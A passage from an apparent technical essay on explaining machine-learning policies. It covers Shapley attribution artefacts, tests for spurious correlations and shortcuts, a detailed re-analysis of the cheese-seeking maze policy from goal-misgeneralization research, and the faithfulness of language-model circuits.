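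Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often marginal filling gives wrong explanations, using data for which they knew the right ones. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In an ordinary point, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the 1% that are outliers, the first five features are close to the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest Shapley values. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the features had almost no noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Marginal filling can splice together a point near 0 and a point near 1, which creates a new outlier, so the explanations partly reflected the model's response to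 these artificial outliers. Conditional filling produced far fewer errors.

People may not notice when an explanation relies on impossible combinations of feature values. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, analysts found explanations clearest when they came from a variant that fills in each absent feature separately, which makes such combinations even more likely.

Conditional filling has the opposite fault, because it can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) includes a linear model with such a feature, whose importance is 1.28 under conditional filling and exactly 0 under marginal filling. The credit comes from the feature's correlation with one that the model does use. For instance, if the used feature has a weight of 2, both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the unused feature alone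 predicts $2^2 \times 0.8^2 = 2.56$ of the output's variance. Its Shapley share is half of that, or 1.28.

It therefore helps to compute attributions with both conditional and marginal filling. If the sign of a feature's attribution changes between decisions only under conditional filling, correlation is the likely cause, as with the road-sign vehicle's distance reading. If it changes only under marginal filling, the analyst should check which inputs the method used. If the two methods agree, the filling is less likely to be the cause, but the analyst still has to change the feature and see what the policy does.

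Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to keep the advantages of both. They train a classifier $g$ to recognize realistic inputs, fix the known features, fill in the rest as marginal filling would, and average only over the results that pass:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}.$$

Here $g$ is close to 1 for a realistic input and close to 0 otherwise. The same filter works for direct queries. If the lengthened gap is unrealistic in combination with the other features, the analyst discards that comparison.

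But no filter can separate two features that always vary together. On the road-sign vehicle's route, only two combinations occur: 10 miles with a right arrow, and 2 miles with a left arrow. Filtering out all other combinations reproduces the conditional attributions of −0.25 and +0.25 for distance. Another vehicle that ignored the arrow and turned right whenever the distance exceeded 5 miles would make the same turns on this route and get the same attributions. Frye and colleagues point out that conditional filling gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data.

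Telling the vehicles apart requires showing them a sign with a left arrow and 10 miles to go. This route has no such sign, but another easily could. The input an analyst needs may therefore be one that is possible but missing from the data.

For this reason, the rule in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) is too strict for diagnosing exceptions. Under this rule, an attribution is valid only if it is based on unmodified data. The paper's method compares how common a feature's value is among cases with the same prediction to how common it is among the rest, and makes no new queries to the classifier. That rules out artefacts from impossible inputs, but it also makes the two vehicles indistinguishable.

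### GRANITE and the sources of disagreement

Attribution methods can disagree even when all of them are working correctly. Interactions are one reason, as Laberge and colleagues showed for three common methods. *GRANITE* adds dependence among features as the other, and gives an example that contains both:

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4.$$

$X_1$ follows a standard normal distribution. $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or +1 with equal probability. $X_4$ is normally distributed with mean $X_3$, so those two are dependent, and the other features are independent.

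Raising $X_1$ by one unit changes the output by $3X_2$, which is +3 in half of the cases and −3 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so an average curve makes $X_1$ look useless. For a case with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$, three methods give three answers:

| Contribution of $X_1$ | All cases | Only cases with $X_2 = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0 | −3 |
| Shapley value | −1.5 | −3 |
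| Full effect, including the whole interaction | −3 | −3 |

Splitting the cases by $X_2$ removes the disagreement, because $X_2$ is constant within each group and the interaction turns into an ordinary straight line.

Marginal and conditional filling disagree about $X_4$ because $X_3$ is more likely to be +1 when $X_4$ is high, not because of an interaction. The average effect of $X_4$ is $2X_4$ under marginal filling and $2X_4 + \mathbb{E}[X_3 \mid X_4]$ under conditional filling. At $X_4 = 1$, these are 2 and about 2.76. Splitting by $X_3$ makes them agree, since $X_3$ is then fixed within each group.

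If we put a minus sign in front of $X_3$ in the example, the dependence between $X_3$ and $X_4$ is enough to produce a false reversal. Raising $X_3$ alone now always lowers the output. But because $X_4$ tends to rise with $X_3$ and has twice the weight, the average output is $-1 + 2 = 1$ when $X_3$ is +1 and $1 - 2 = -1$ when it is −1. Conditional filling would therefore wrongly show a high $X_3$ pushing the output up.

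GRANITE looks for splits that reduce the disagreement between methods due to either interactions or dependence. If a split that targets interactions brings the methods closer to agreement, the reversal may well be real, but if that takes a split that targets dependence, an artefact is more likely. With a gradient-boosted model on held-out bike-rental data, 4% of the disagreement due to interactions and 11% of the disagreement due to dependence remained after three levels of splits.

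The method works best when an effect changes abruptly, as in the example, and may need many regions when the change is smooth. Like GADGET, it can miss rare reversals, because by default each of its regions must contain at least 20 cases.

### Switching the effect on and off

If the policy reverses its response on realistic inputs, the exception is real, but the analyst still has to check whether they have found the right condition for it. A condition that fails to predict new exceptions doesn't support a second strategy. The failure doesn't show that the policy is responding to something irrelevant either, so the accurate label for the exception is "unexplained".

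A condition can predict exceptions well without causing them. Sirens and flashing lights usually come together, so either would predict the robot's reversals even if it responded only to the lights. The way to find out is to change one while keeping the other. For the toy robot, this takes four evaluations, two with each marker value:

$$[f(g+1,-1)-f(g,-1)] - [f(g+1,+1)-f(g,+1)] = -2-2 = -4.$$

Changing the marker from +1 to −1 therefore changes the effect from +2 to −2. It is best to test the condition in both directions, by adding it to ordinary decisions and removing it from exceptions. If the reversal still happens with the siren off, as long as the lights are flashing, the siren is the wrong condition.

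Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues turned this kind of edit into a score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image classifiers on data in which a signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, accompanied one class. They then added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model spurious if the share was above 85% and normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class. The corresponding score for a reversal is the share of ordinary decisions in which adding the condition changes the direction of the gap's effect, and it is 100% for the toy robot.

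Their experiments also show why attributions are a poor substitute for the edit. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted a signal that the model ignored. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods helped people detect a model's reliance on a signal they hadn't been told about.

The edit must not be a fat-hand intervention, which changes other features besides the one being tested. Sending an ambulance down the simulated road would change the gap as well as the sound, but placing it around the corner would leave the gap unchanged.

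### A siren or a sticker

Imagine two robots that both follow $f = 2gc$. For one of them, the marker is −1 when a siren is sounding nearby. For the other, it is −1 when there is a sticker at the edge of the camera lens, where it hides nothing. Both conditions occur in 5% of decisions, independently of the gap. Here is the same decision for each robot, with a gap of +1 and a marker of −1:

| | Siren | Sticker |
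|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the gap | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Attribution to the marker | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Effect of the gap per unit | −2 | −2 |
| Change in that effect when the marker goes from +1 to −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Does the condition change what happens on the road? | Yes | No |

The first four rows must match because they depend only on the policy and on how often each input occurs, not on what the marker stands for. A better attribution method or more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

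The last row requires knowledge of the street. It helps to ask whether the condition changes the consequences of crossing when everything else stays the same. A siren changes them, since an ambulance may be about to come through a gap that looks safe. The sticker doesn't affect the traffic, but it would matter if it covered part of the view, because an apparently long gap might then contain a vehicle that the camera couldn't see. Adebayo and colleagues likewise say that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

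Researchers don't agree on what "spurious" means, either. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found four main criteria, with some papers using more than one. A correlation counted as spurious if it failed to generalize (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), caused harm (28%) or was something a person wouldn't use (18%). Only 4% used a causal definition, although that is the standard meaning in statistics.

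Under the relevance criterion, the diagnosis depends on how the analyst defines the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a tench, which a standard image collection labels simply "tench". The angler is irrelevant to naming the fish but relevant to describing the picture. Similarly, the verdict on the siren could depend on whether the analyst defines the robot's task as "deliver parcels quickly" or "deliver parcels without obstructing emergency services".

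### Whether the switch helps

A policy can respond badly to a condition that is relevant to its task. With the siren on, the toy robot is less willing to cross as the gap gets longer, which might be wise, but more willing to cross as the gap gets shorter. At a gap of −1, the siren raises the robot's score from −2 to +2, so the robot steps out in front of traffic. This is a second strategy because the siren is relevant to the task, but it is a terrible one. A good strategy would lower the score at every gap when the siren is on.

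To test whether the switch helps, the analyst can run the same siren scenes twice in a simulator, once with the true marker and once with the marker held at +1, as if the robot couldn't hear the siren. The analyst can then compare collisions and delays between the two runs.

The outcome is a better guide than intuition, because a response can look absurd and still be right. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is

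$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Take a patient with a glucose level of 125. By Bayes' rule, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if breakfast contained 20 grams of carbohydrate, but only 3% if it contained 60 grams. A larger breakfast lowers the probability because it accounts for more of the glucose.

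Anyone who expected carbohydrate to count as evidence for diabetes would record this as a reversal. Martin and Haufe regard the negative attribution as misleading, since breakfast doesn't protect anyone from diabetes, and their causal version of the Shapley value reduces it to zero. That correction is right for studying the causes of diabetes but would be wrong for checking a diagnostic policy. At a given glucose level, the policy should treat diabetes as less likely if the patient has eaten breakfast, and a score of zero would hide that response.

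### Shortcuts that work until conditions change

Some responses help in one setting and fail in another, such as those of the Pong agents that judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that easily beat its opponent in the original game but could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden. Using the opponent's paddle isn't obviously a mistake in the original game, where it is good evidence about the ball, but it becomes one when the paddle stops tracking the ball.

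A correlation can be dependable without being causal. Bell and Wang point out that the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model could predict tides reasonably well from moonlight for as long as both continue to follow the moon. The link between the paddle and the ball, however, lasts only until somebody reprograms the opponent. A diagnosis of a shortcut therefore has to name the distribution of decisions in which the shortcut works.

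To test for a shortcut, the analyst breaks the correlation it relies on while keeping the task possible, and preferably makes the task easier. Blüml and colleagues had people play 15 altered games. Human scores rose sharply in 11 and clearly in two more, but IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance in ten of the 15. People also did worse in the altered Ms. Pac-Man, so an agent's lower score there is much weaker evidence of a shortcut.

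The delivery robot could learn something similar. Suppose that at the depot where it trained, every parcel with a red label goes to an address beside a fire station. Traffic there pulls over just before an engine comes out, which leaves a long gap that the robot shouldn't use. The robot learns to avoid long gaps when the label is red. The label predicts the exceptions, editing it changes how gap length affects the robot's decision, and avoiding those gaps prevents collisions, although the label has no influence on the traffic.

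The analyst can separate the effect of the label from that of the location by simulating all four combinations of red or white label, at the fire station or elsewhere. If the reversal also occurs with red labels on other streets, the robot has a spurious sensitivity that happens to be useful on one route. At a depot that puts red labels on express parcels, the robot would refuse good gaps throughout the town, and when carrying a parcel with a white label, it would pull out in front of the fire engine.

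A batch of exceptions can also have several causes. Of 50 apparent reversals, 40 might involve a siren, eight a sticker and two a measurement error. One diagnosis for all 50 would be wrong for at least ten of them, so the analyst should run the checks separately for each group.

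## A worked check: the maze-solving policy

In 2023, a small research team tried to explain the exceptions in a real policy, a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The network came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which studies agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. The network takes an image of the whole maze as input and moves the mouse one square at a time. Reaching the cheese earns a reward and ends the episode.

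Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the policy, each with the cheese somewhere in a square block at the top right of the maze. The block ranged from a single square to 15 by 15. When the cheese was always in the corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies the version trained with a 5 by 5 block. In new mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, this mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes heads for the corner, and occasionally reaches neither.

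The team had posted a first analysis in March 2023 under the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023). It used four distances to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese, and one coefficient had an unexpected sign. The mouse seemed more likely to get the cheese when it had to choose far from the corner, although the coefficient had the opposite sign when that distance was the only predictor. A reader warned that correlated features can make even the sign of a coefficient misleading, and the team responded with a fuller analysis.

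### From 10,000 runs to 5,239 choices

The researchers drew 10,000 random mazes and ran the policy once in each. In many of them, the cheese lay on the way to the corner, so the run couldn't show which destination the policy was heading for. The researchers therefore kept only mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in the top-right block, because they wanted to study behaviour outside the training conditions. These exclusions left 5,239 runs.

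The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so "it goes to the cheese" is false in about 1,500 of them. This figure covers only mazes with a real choice, and the rate over all new mazes would be different. Each run used a different maze, so the sample doesn't contain many similar decisions from one episode.

### A coefficient that changed sign

The surrogate model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability $p$ of reaching the cheese:

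$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k.$$

A negative coefficient means a larger distance makes success less likely, with the other features held fixed. The researchers fitted the model on 80% of the mazes and measured its accuracy on the rest. They also penalized large coefficients, which pushes the less useful ones towards zero.

Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. Of eleven candidate features, six did better than that on their own, and each had a negative coefficient. Putting all six in one regression raised the accuracy to 84.1% but changed two of the signs:

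| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to top-right block | 77.5% | negative | +0.282 |
| Straight line, cheese to corner square | 77.3% | negative | −2.522 |
| Straight line, decision square to cheese | 76.1% | negative | −0.523 |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 75.4% | negative | −1.200 |
| Steps, cheese to top-right block | 73.5% | negative | −0.003 |
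| Steps, cheese to corner square | 73.2% | negative | +1.142 |

(The 2023 paper prints −0.523 without its minus sign. This is almost certainly a misprint, since Mini and colleagues list the coefficient among those that never changed sign.)

Taken at face value, the +1.142 in the last row means that the mouse is more likely to get the cheese when the cheese is a longer walk from the corner. But the layout of the mazes gives this coefficient a different meaning. The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares, and the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square. It follows that

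$$\text{steps(cheese, corner)} = \text{steps(cheese, decision)} + \text{steps(decision, corner)}.$$

Suppose the cheese is 6 steps from the decision square and the corner is 10, for a total of 16. If the cheese stays 6 steps away, the total can rise to 26 only if the corner is 20 steps away. So once the regression includes the steps to the cheese, the coefficient on the total reflects the length of the walk to the corner. A longer walk to the corner could well make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese, as another reader suggested to explain the odd sign in the March post. When the total is the only feature, it combines both walks, and a longer walk to the cheese has the opposite effect.

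The team dismissed such features because they helped only when their signs flipped, and because no intuitive mechanism came to mind. That may have been too hasty. When the team added only the number of steps from cheese to corner to the three features they eventually kept, the step count's coefficient was +1.099 and the accuracy matched that of all six features. The positive sign is misleading if read as an effect of moving the cheese away from the corner, but it may reflect a real effect of the length of the walk to the corner. Lengthening only that walk in an edited maze would test this.

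### Which features survived

The three features that kept their negative signs were the straight-line distance from cheese to corner, the number of steps from decision square to cheese, and the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese. A regression on these alone was right 82.4% of the time, with coefficients of −1.405, −0.577 and −0.516.

The last two of these distances have a correlation of 0.886, so the team checked whether their signs could be trusted. The variance inflation factor is the square of the standard-error ratio calculated earlier for gaps in seconds and metres, extended to any number of features:

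$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of feature $j$'s variance that the other features predict. The factors were 4.64 for the steps and 4.66 for the straight line, just above the usual warning level of 4. The correlation between the two distances accounts for nearly all of this, since $1/(1-0.886^2) = 4.65$. Factors of this size leave the coefficients about as precise as some 1,100 mazes would if the features were uncorrelated, which is still a fair amount of data.

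The straight-line distance from cheese to corner had a factor of only 1.05 in this regression. In the regression with all six features, its factor was about 108, because the distance to the corner square and the distance to the surrounding block are almost the same. Their separate coefficients there, −2.522 and +0.282, therefore mean very little.

The researchers then refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and only the three chosen features never changed sign. Overlap between the splits weakens this evidence, because any two share about 80% of their training mazes. The researchers also tried 200 random subsets of the features, and the two distances to the cheese kept their signs every time. For the third feature, the discussion under the March post reports a few sign changes, but the later paper reports none.

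A second batch of 10,000 runs was a better test. Most of the results held up, including which features flipped. The exception was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Dropping it from the three-feature regression lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in the first batch, or about 37 mazes in 5,239, but did not lower it in the second.

Accuracy alone would not have identified this feature as the doubtful one. In the first batch, dropping the number of steps to the cheese reduced accuracy even less, by 0.5 points, while dropping both distances to the cheese reduced it by about 5. Distance to the cheese clearly helps to predict the outcome, but the two measures of it are so similar that the regression can hardly separate their effects.

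### Editing the mazes

Changing one distance while keeping the others fixed can separate their effects. The researchers redrew walls by hand to lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. The mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese.

In these edited mazes, they measured the probability that the mouse's first move was towards the cheese, rather than whether it reached the cheese. This matters because the policy is stochastic, so a longer route gives the mouse more chances to make a wrong move. If the mouse had a 98% chance of making the right move at each step and never recovered from an error, it would complete a 5-step route 90% of the time but a 30-step route only 55% of the time. Someone running a regression on arrivals could mistake this difference for a lower probability of setting out towards the cheese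 when the route is long.

Edited mazes also supported the effect of the straight-line distance from cheese to corner. In one maze from the March post, the mouse makes a four-square detour to get cheese near the corner. In another, it won't make a two-square detour for cheese that is closer to the mouse but farther from the corner. The team picked these mazes to illustrate the effect, so the pair doesn't show how often this happens.

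The straight line from decision square to cheese is harder to isolate, and the few edits the researchers tried gave mixed results. Putting the evidence together:

| Feature | Accuracy lost without it | Second batch | Edited mazes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cheese to corner | 6.5 points | held up | support it | probably real |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 0.5 points | held up | support it | probably real |
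| Straight line, decision square to cheese | 0.7 points | added nothing | mixed | doubtful |

Regressions on 13 of the 15 networks, including this one, show a similar pattern. The first two coefficients are negative in all 13. The third is negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, and the other networks are different policies, so their results are at most indirect evidence about this one.

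The team acknowledged that its statistics were not fully rigorous and relied partly on experience with the mazes. Turner, who supervised the project, later regretted making the doubtful feature a headline result of the March post. The main text of the later paper still concludes that visual closeness to the cheese activates pursuit of it, but the appendix is more cautious.

### Replacing the cheese signal

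The regressions treat the network as a black box, but the researchers also examined its internals. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around, watched the grids, and found eleven channels that seemed to track its position.

If those channels carry only the cheese's position, their contents should be interchangeable between any two mazes with the cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling:

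1. Run the network on the maze under study and on a second maze.
2. Replace the eleven channels in the first run with those from the second.
3. Let the network finish its calculation and see whether its most likely action at the decision square has changed.

Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the channels help pass the cheese's location to the rest of the network. They also carry other information, since otherwise the action would never have changed when the cheese was in the same place.

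An earlier version of the test included a control. It measured the average change in action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. However, replacing these channels changed behaviour more than replacing the others did, even when the cheese was in the same place. The researchers considered this result weaker than their hypothesis predicted. They suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the policy, and pointed out that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

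The cheese also affects the mouse through routes other than the eleven channels. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often drew the mouse towards the matching part of the maze, and editing all eleven worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still.

### Several goals or one

Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails. The main alternative is a single utility function, a fixed scale of value that the policy tries to maximize everywhere. In its simplest form, the cheese and the corner have fixed values $V_1$ and $V_2$, and each step of delay multiplies a value by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. If the cheese is $s$ steps away and the corner $t$ steps away, the mouse should choose the cheese when

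$$V_1\gamma^{s} > V_2\gamma^{t}.$$

This rule explains why a longer walk to the cheese discourages the mouse. It would also explain the positive coefficient that the team dismissed, because a longer walk to the corner makes the corner less attractive. But it doesn't include straight-line distances, and the straight-line distance from cheese to corner was the strongest predictor. So this simple version is probably wrong, even if we ignore the doubtful third feature.

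A more complicated utility function might still work. The team proposed one in which the mouse gains value on every turn for being near the corner, gets a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. They doubted it would predict the mouse's behaviour well but thought it deserved a fair test. They also noted that data from one decision square per maze can't distinguish a mouse whose priorities change as it moves from one with a fixed but complicated utility function.

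Later work on the same network complicates the idea of a corner goal. In *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), the mouse faces a maze with no walls and no cheese. It heads for the top right when near certain edges and corners, but shows no clear preference in the middle. Adding cheese changes the mouse's behaviour mainly near the cheese. This fits the idea that different influences take over in different places. However, the policy never trained on mazes without walls, so its behaviour there may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary mazes.

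*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) suggests that some of the corner-seeking comes from a misleading direction signal. When the cheese is in the top-right block, high activity in one late channel almost always means that the way to the cheese is up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still goes up about 95% of the time when this channel is highly active, but usually misses the cheese. Switching the channel off in 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right raised the success rate from 40% to 52%. A mouse could end up in the corner partly because going up used to lead to the cheese, even if the network assigns no value to the corner.

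A single scale of value can also describe some maze agents quite well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. For each agent, they fitted one score per object and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs. This shows that an agent can behave consistently with a single ranking in situations its training never covered. It doesn't show that one utility function would explain the cheese-seeking mouse, because the scores rank objects and ignore distances.

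We can diagnose the exceptions without settling this debate. They are real behaviour rather than artefacts, because the mouse passes up the cheese in ordinary, solvable mazes. The corner was a good guide to the cheese's location during training, but it isn't in the new mazes, and cheese is worth just as much far from the corner as near it. If the task is to find the cheese wherever it is, the mouse's attraction to the corner is a spurious sensitivity.

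## Whether different internal circuits mean different strategies

One might try to settle the debate about the mouse's goals by looking inside the network. If one set of components steered the mouse to the cheese and another steered it to the corner, that would look like two strategies. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of components and connections that they propose carries out a task in a network. Most of their work concerns language models, which are also policies because they map a text to a probability for each possible next word.

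### How researchers find and test a circuit

A standard test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Language models process the sentence using attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each word. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components can use, so a connection, or edge, runs from each component to every later one. GPT-2 Small, an old model still used in much of this research, has 32,491 edges.

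To measure how much one edge matters, researchers run the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one, for example with a new name in place of the second "John". They then repeat the first run, but make the edge carry what it carried in the second, and note how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes. Large models have too many edges to test one at a time, so methods such as EAP-IG estimate the changes from gradients. Either way, each edge $e$ gets an attribution $s(e, x_i)$ for each example $x_i$, and the usual next step is to average:

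$$\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e, x_i).$$

The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces the model's behaviour well enough. Averaging can also hide exceptions here. An edge whose attribution is 1 on 5% of examples and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.05, so it ranks below an edge whose attribution is 0.1 on every example.

To test the circuit, researchers replace the activity on every edge outside it, either with values from a corrupted sentence (resample ablation) or with an average over many sentences (mean ablation). A common measure of faithfulness is

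$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average margin by which the right answer outscores the wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same average margin as the model, and 0 means that it does no better than no circuit at all. Scores can also go above 1 or below 0.

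### Circuits that fail on the exceptions

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested how three published circuits perform in the worst case rather than on average. The tasks were to predict the indirect object of a sentence, to name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation, and to complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. For each task, they ran the circuit on a million pairs of original and corrupted inputs and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the circuit's. When the model is nearly certain of one word, a divergence of $D$ means the circuit gives that word a probability of roughly $e^{-D}$.

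| Task | Mean, any pairing | Maximum, any pairing | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The original studies matched the pairs more closely. For indirect objects, the corrupted sentence kept the same place and gift. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mainly paired inputs freely, because the published account of how the circuit works doesn't involve the place or the gift. The choice makes a big difference, since a mean of 5.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6% for the model's preferred word, and a mean of 0.59 to about 55%. Even with matched pairs, the indirect-object circuit was far off in its worst case.

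Six of that circuit's ten worst cases under free pairing involved a kiss or a necklace, although these were only two of the eight possible gifts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They didn't test this, and the other four cases involved a basketball. The later-year circuit was more robust, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases under free pairing.

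Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits on a different kind of exception, the prompts that the model gets wrong. They compared GPT-2 Small with several indirect-object circuits under mean ablation. The circuits gave the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The original hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. The model made only 225 errors on one test set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit like this can match the model's answers almost 99% of the time and still fail to reproduce most of its errors.

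Part of the gap could arise because errors tend to be close decisions, which a small disturbance can change. But the gap persisted in every indirect-object comparison when the team matched errors with equally close correct answers. Restoring attention heads at 63 positions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. The model's errors therefore depend partly on components that the standard circuit leaves out.

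### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit can also be faithful because it contains two mechanisms, meaning two different internal computations. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing tasks on purpose. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half of the examples were sums such as 10 + 50. The other half listed the contents of some boxes and required the model to name what was in one of them. Each circuit contained the top 5% of edges:

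| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on sums | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The sums circuit and the boxes circuit were nearly useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit dedicated to it. The mixed circuit shared 28% of its edges with both dedicated circuits, 15% with only the sums circuit and 55% with only the boxes circuit, while 2% were in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily take it for a single mechanism.

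This depends on the attribution method and the proportions of the mixture. With a cruder method called EAP, the same mixture gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on sums but only 0.08 on boxes, so it mostly failed to capture the second task. When Rai and colleagues mixed indirect objects with a sequence-completion task in GPT-2 Small, the circuit matched a dedicated indirect-object circuit only once indirect objects made up 40% of the examples. A strategy that a policy uses in 5% of its decisions may barely show up in a circuit found by averaging.

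### Transfer between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and compared variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of names or the position of the box in question. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit from one variant worked on the other. The shortfall of circuit $C_i$ on the examples $D_j$ is

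$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test prompts. Across three models, 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither.

The largest drop Rai and colleagues highlight comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on texts that list eight boxes. On questions about the eighth box, the circuit found for the first box scores 0.27, while the eighth box's own circuit scores 0.93. (They describe this as a fall from 0.93 on the first box, but their detailed results give 0.80 there.) The failure is one-way, because the eighth-box circuit scores 1.22 on questions about the first box. That counts as a success under the rule, which penalizes only shortfalls, although 1.22 is slightly farther from the full model's score of 1 than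 the first-box circuit's 0.80 on the same questions.

One-way failures are weak evidence of different mechanisms because a single poor circuit can produce many of them. On texts with three boxes, Qwen's three-box circuit scores only 0.41, while its circuits for two boxes and for four to eight boxes all score at least 0.82. The three-box circuit also falls well short on the texts for each of those other box counts. These pairings make up six of the 86 one-way pairs, and the simplest explanation is that the search found a bad circuit for three boxes.

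If one circuit is merely bad, transfer can't fail in both directions, because the other circuit would easily match the bad circuit's low score on its own variant. When neither circuit transfers, each must be better than the other on its own examples. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven two-way failures as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

Three of the seven two-way failures came from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X". This is the most convincing case because the failure occurred in all three models. Some of the others are marginal. For Qwen's fourth and eighth boxes, one of the two shortfalls is 5.9 percentage points, against a noise threshold of 5.3. The threshold also leaves out an important source of noise, because Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but did not repeat the search for each circuit on new examples.

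Edge overlap hardly predicts which circuits transfer. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed to transfer. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58.

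### Grouping the examples first

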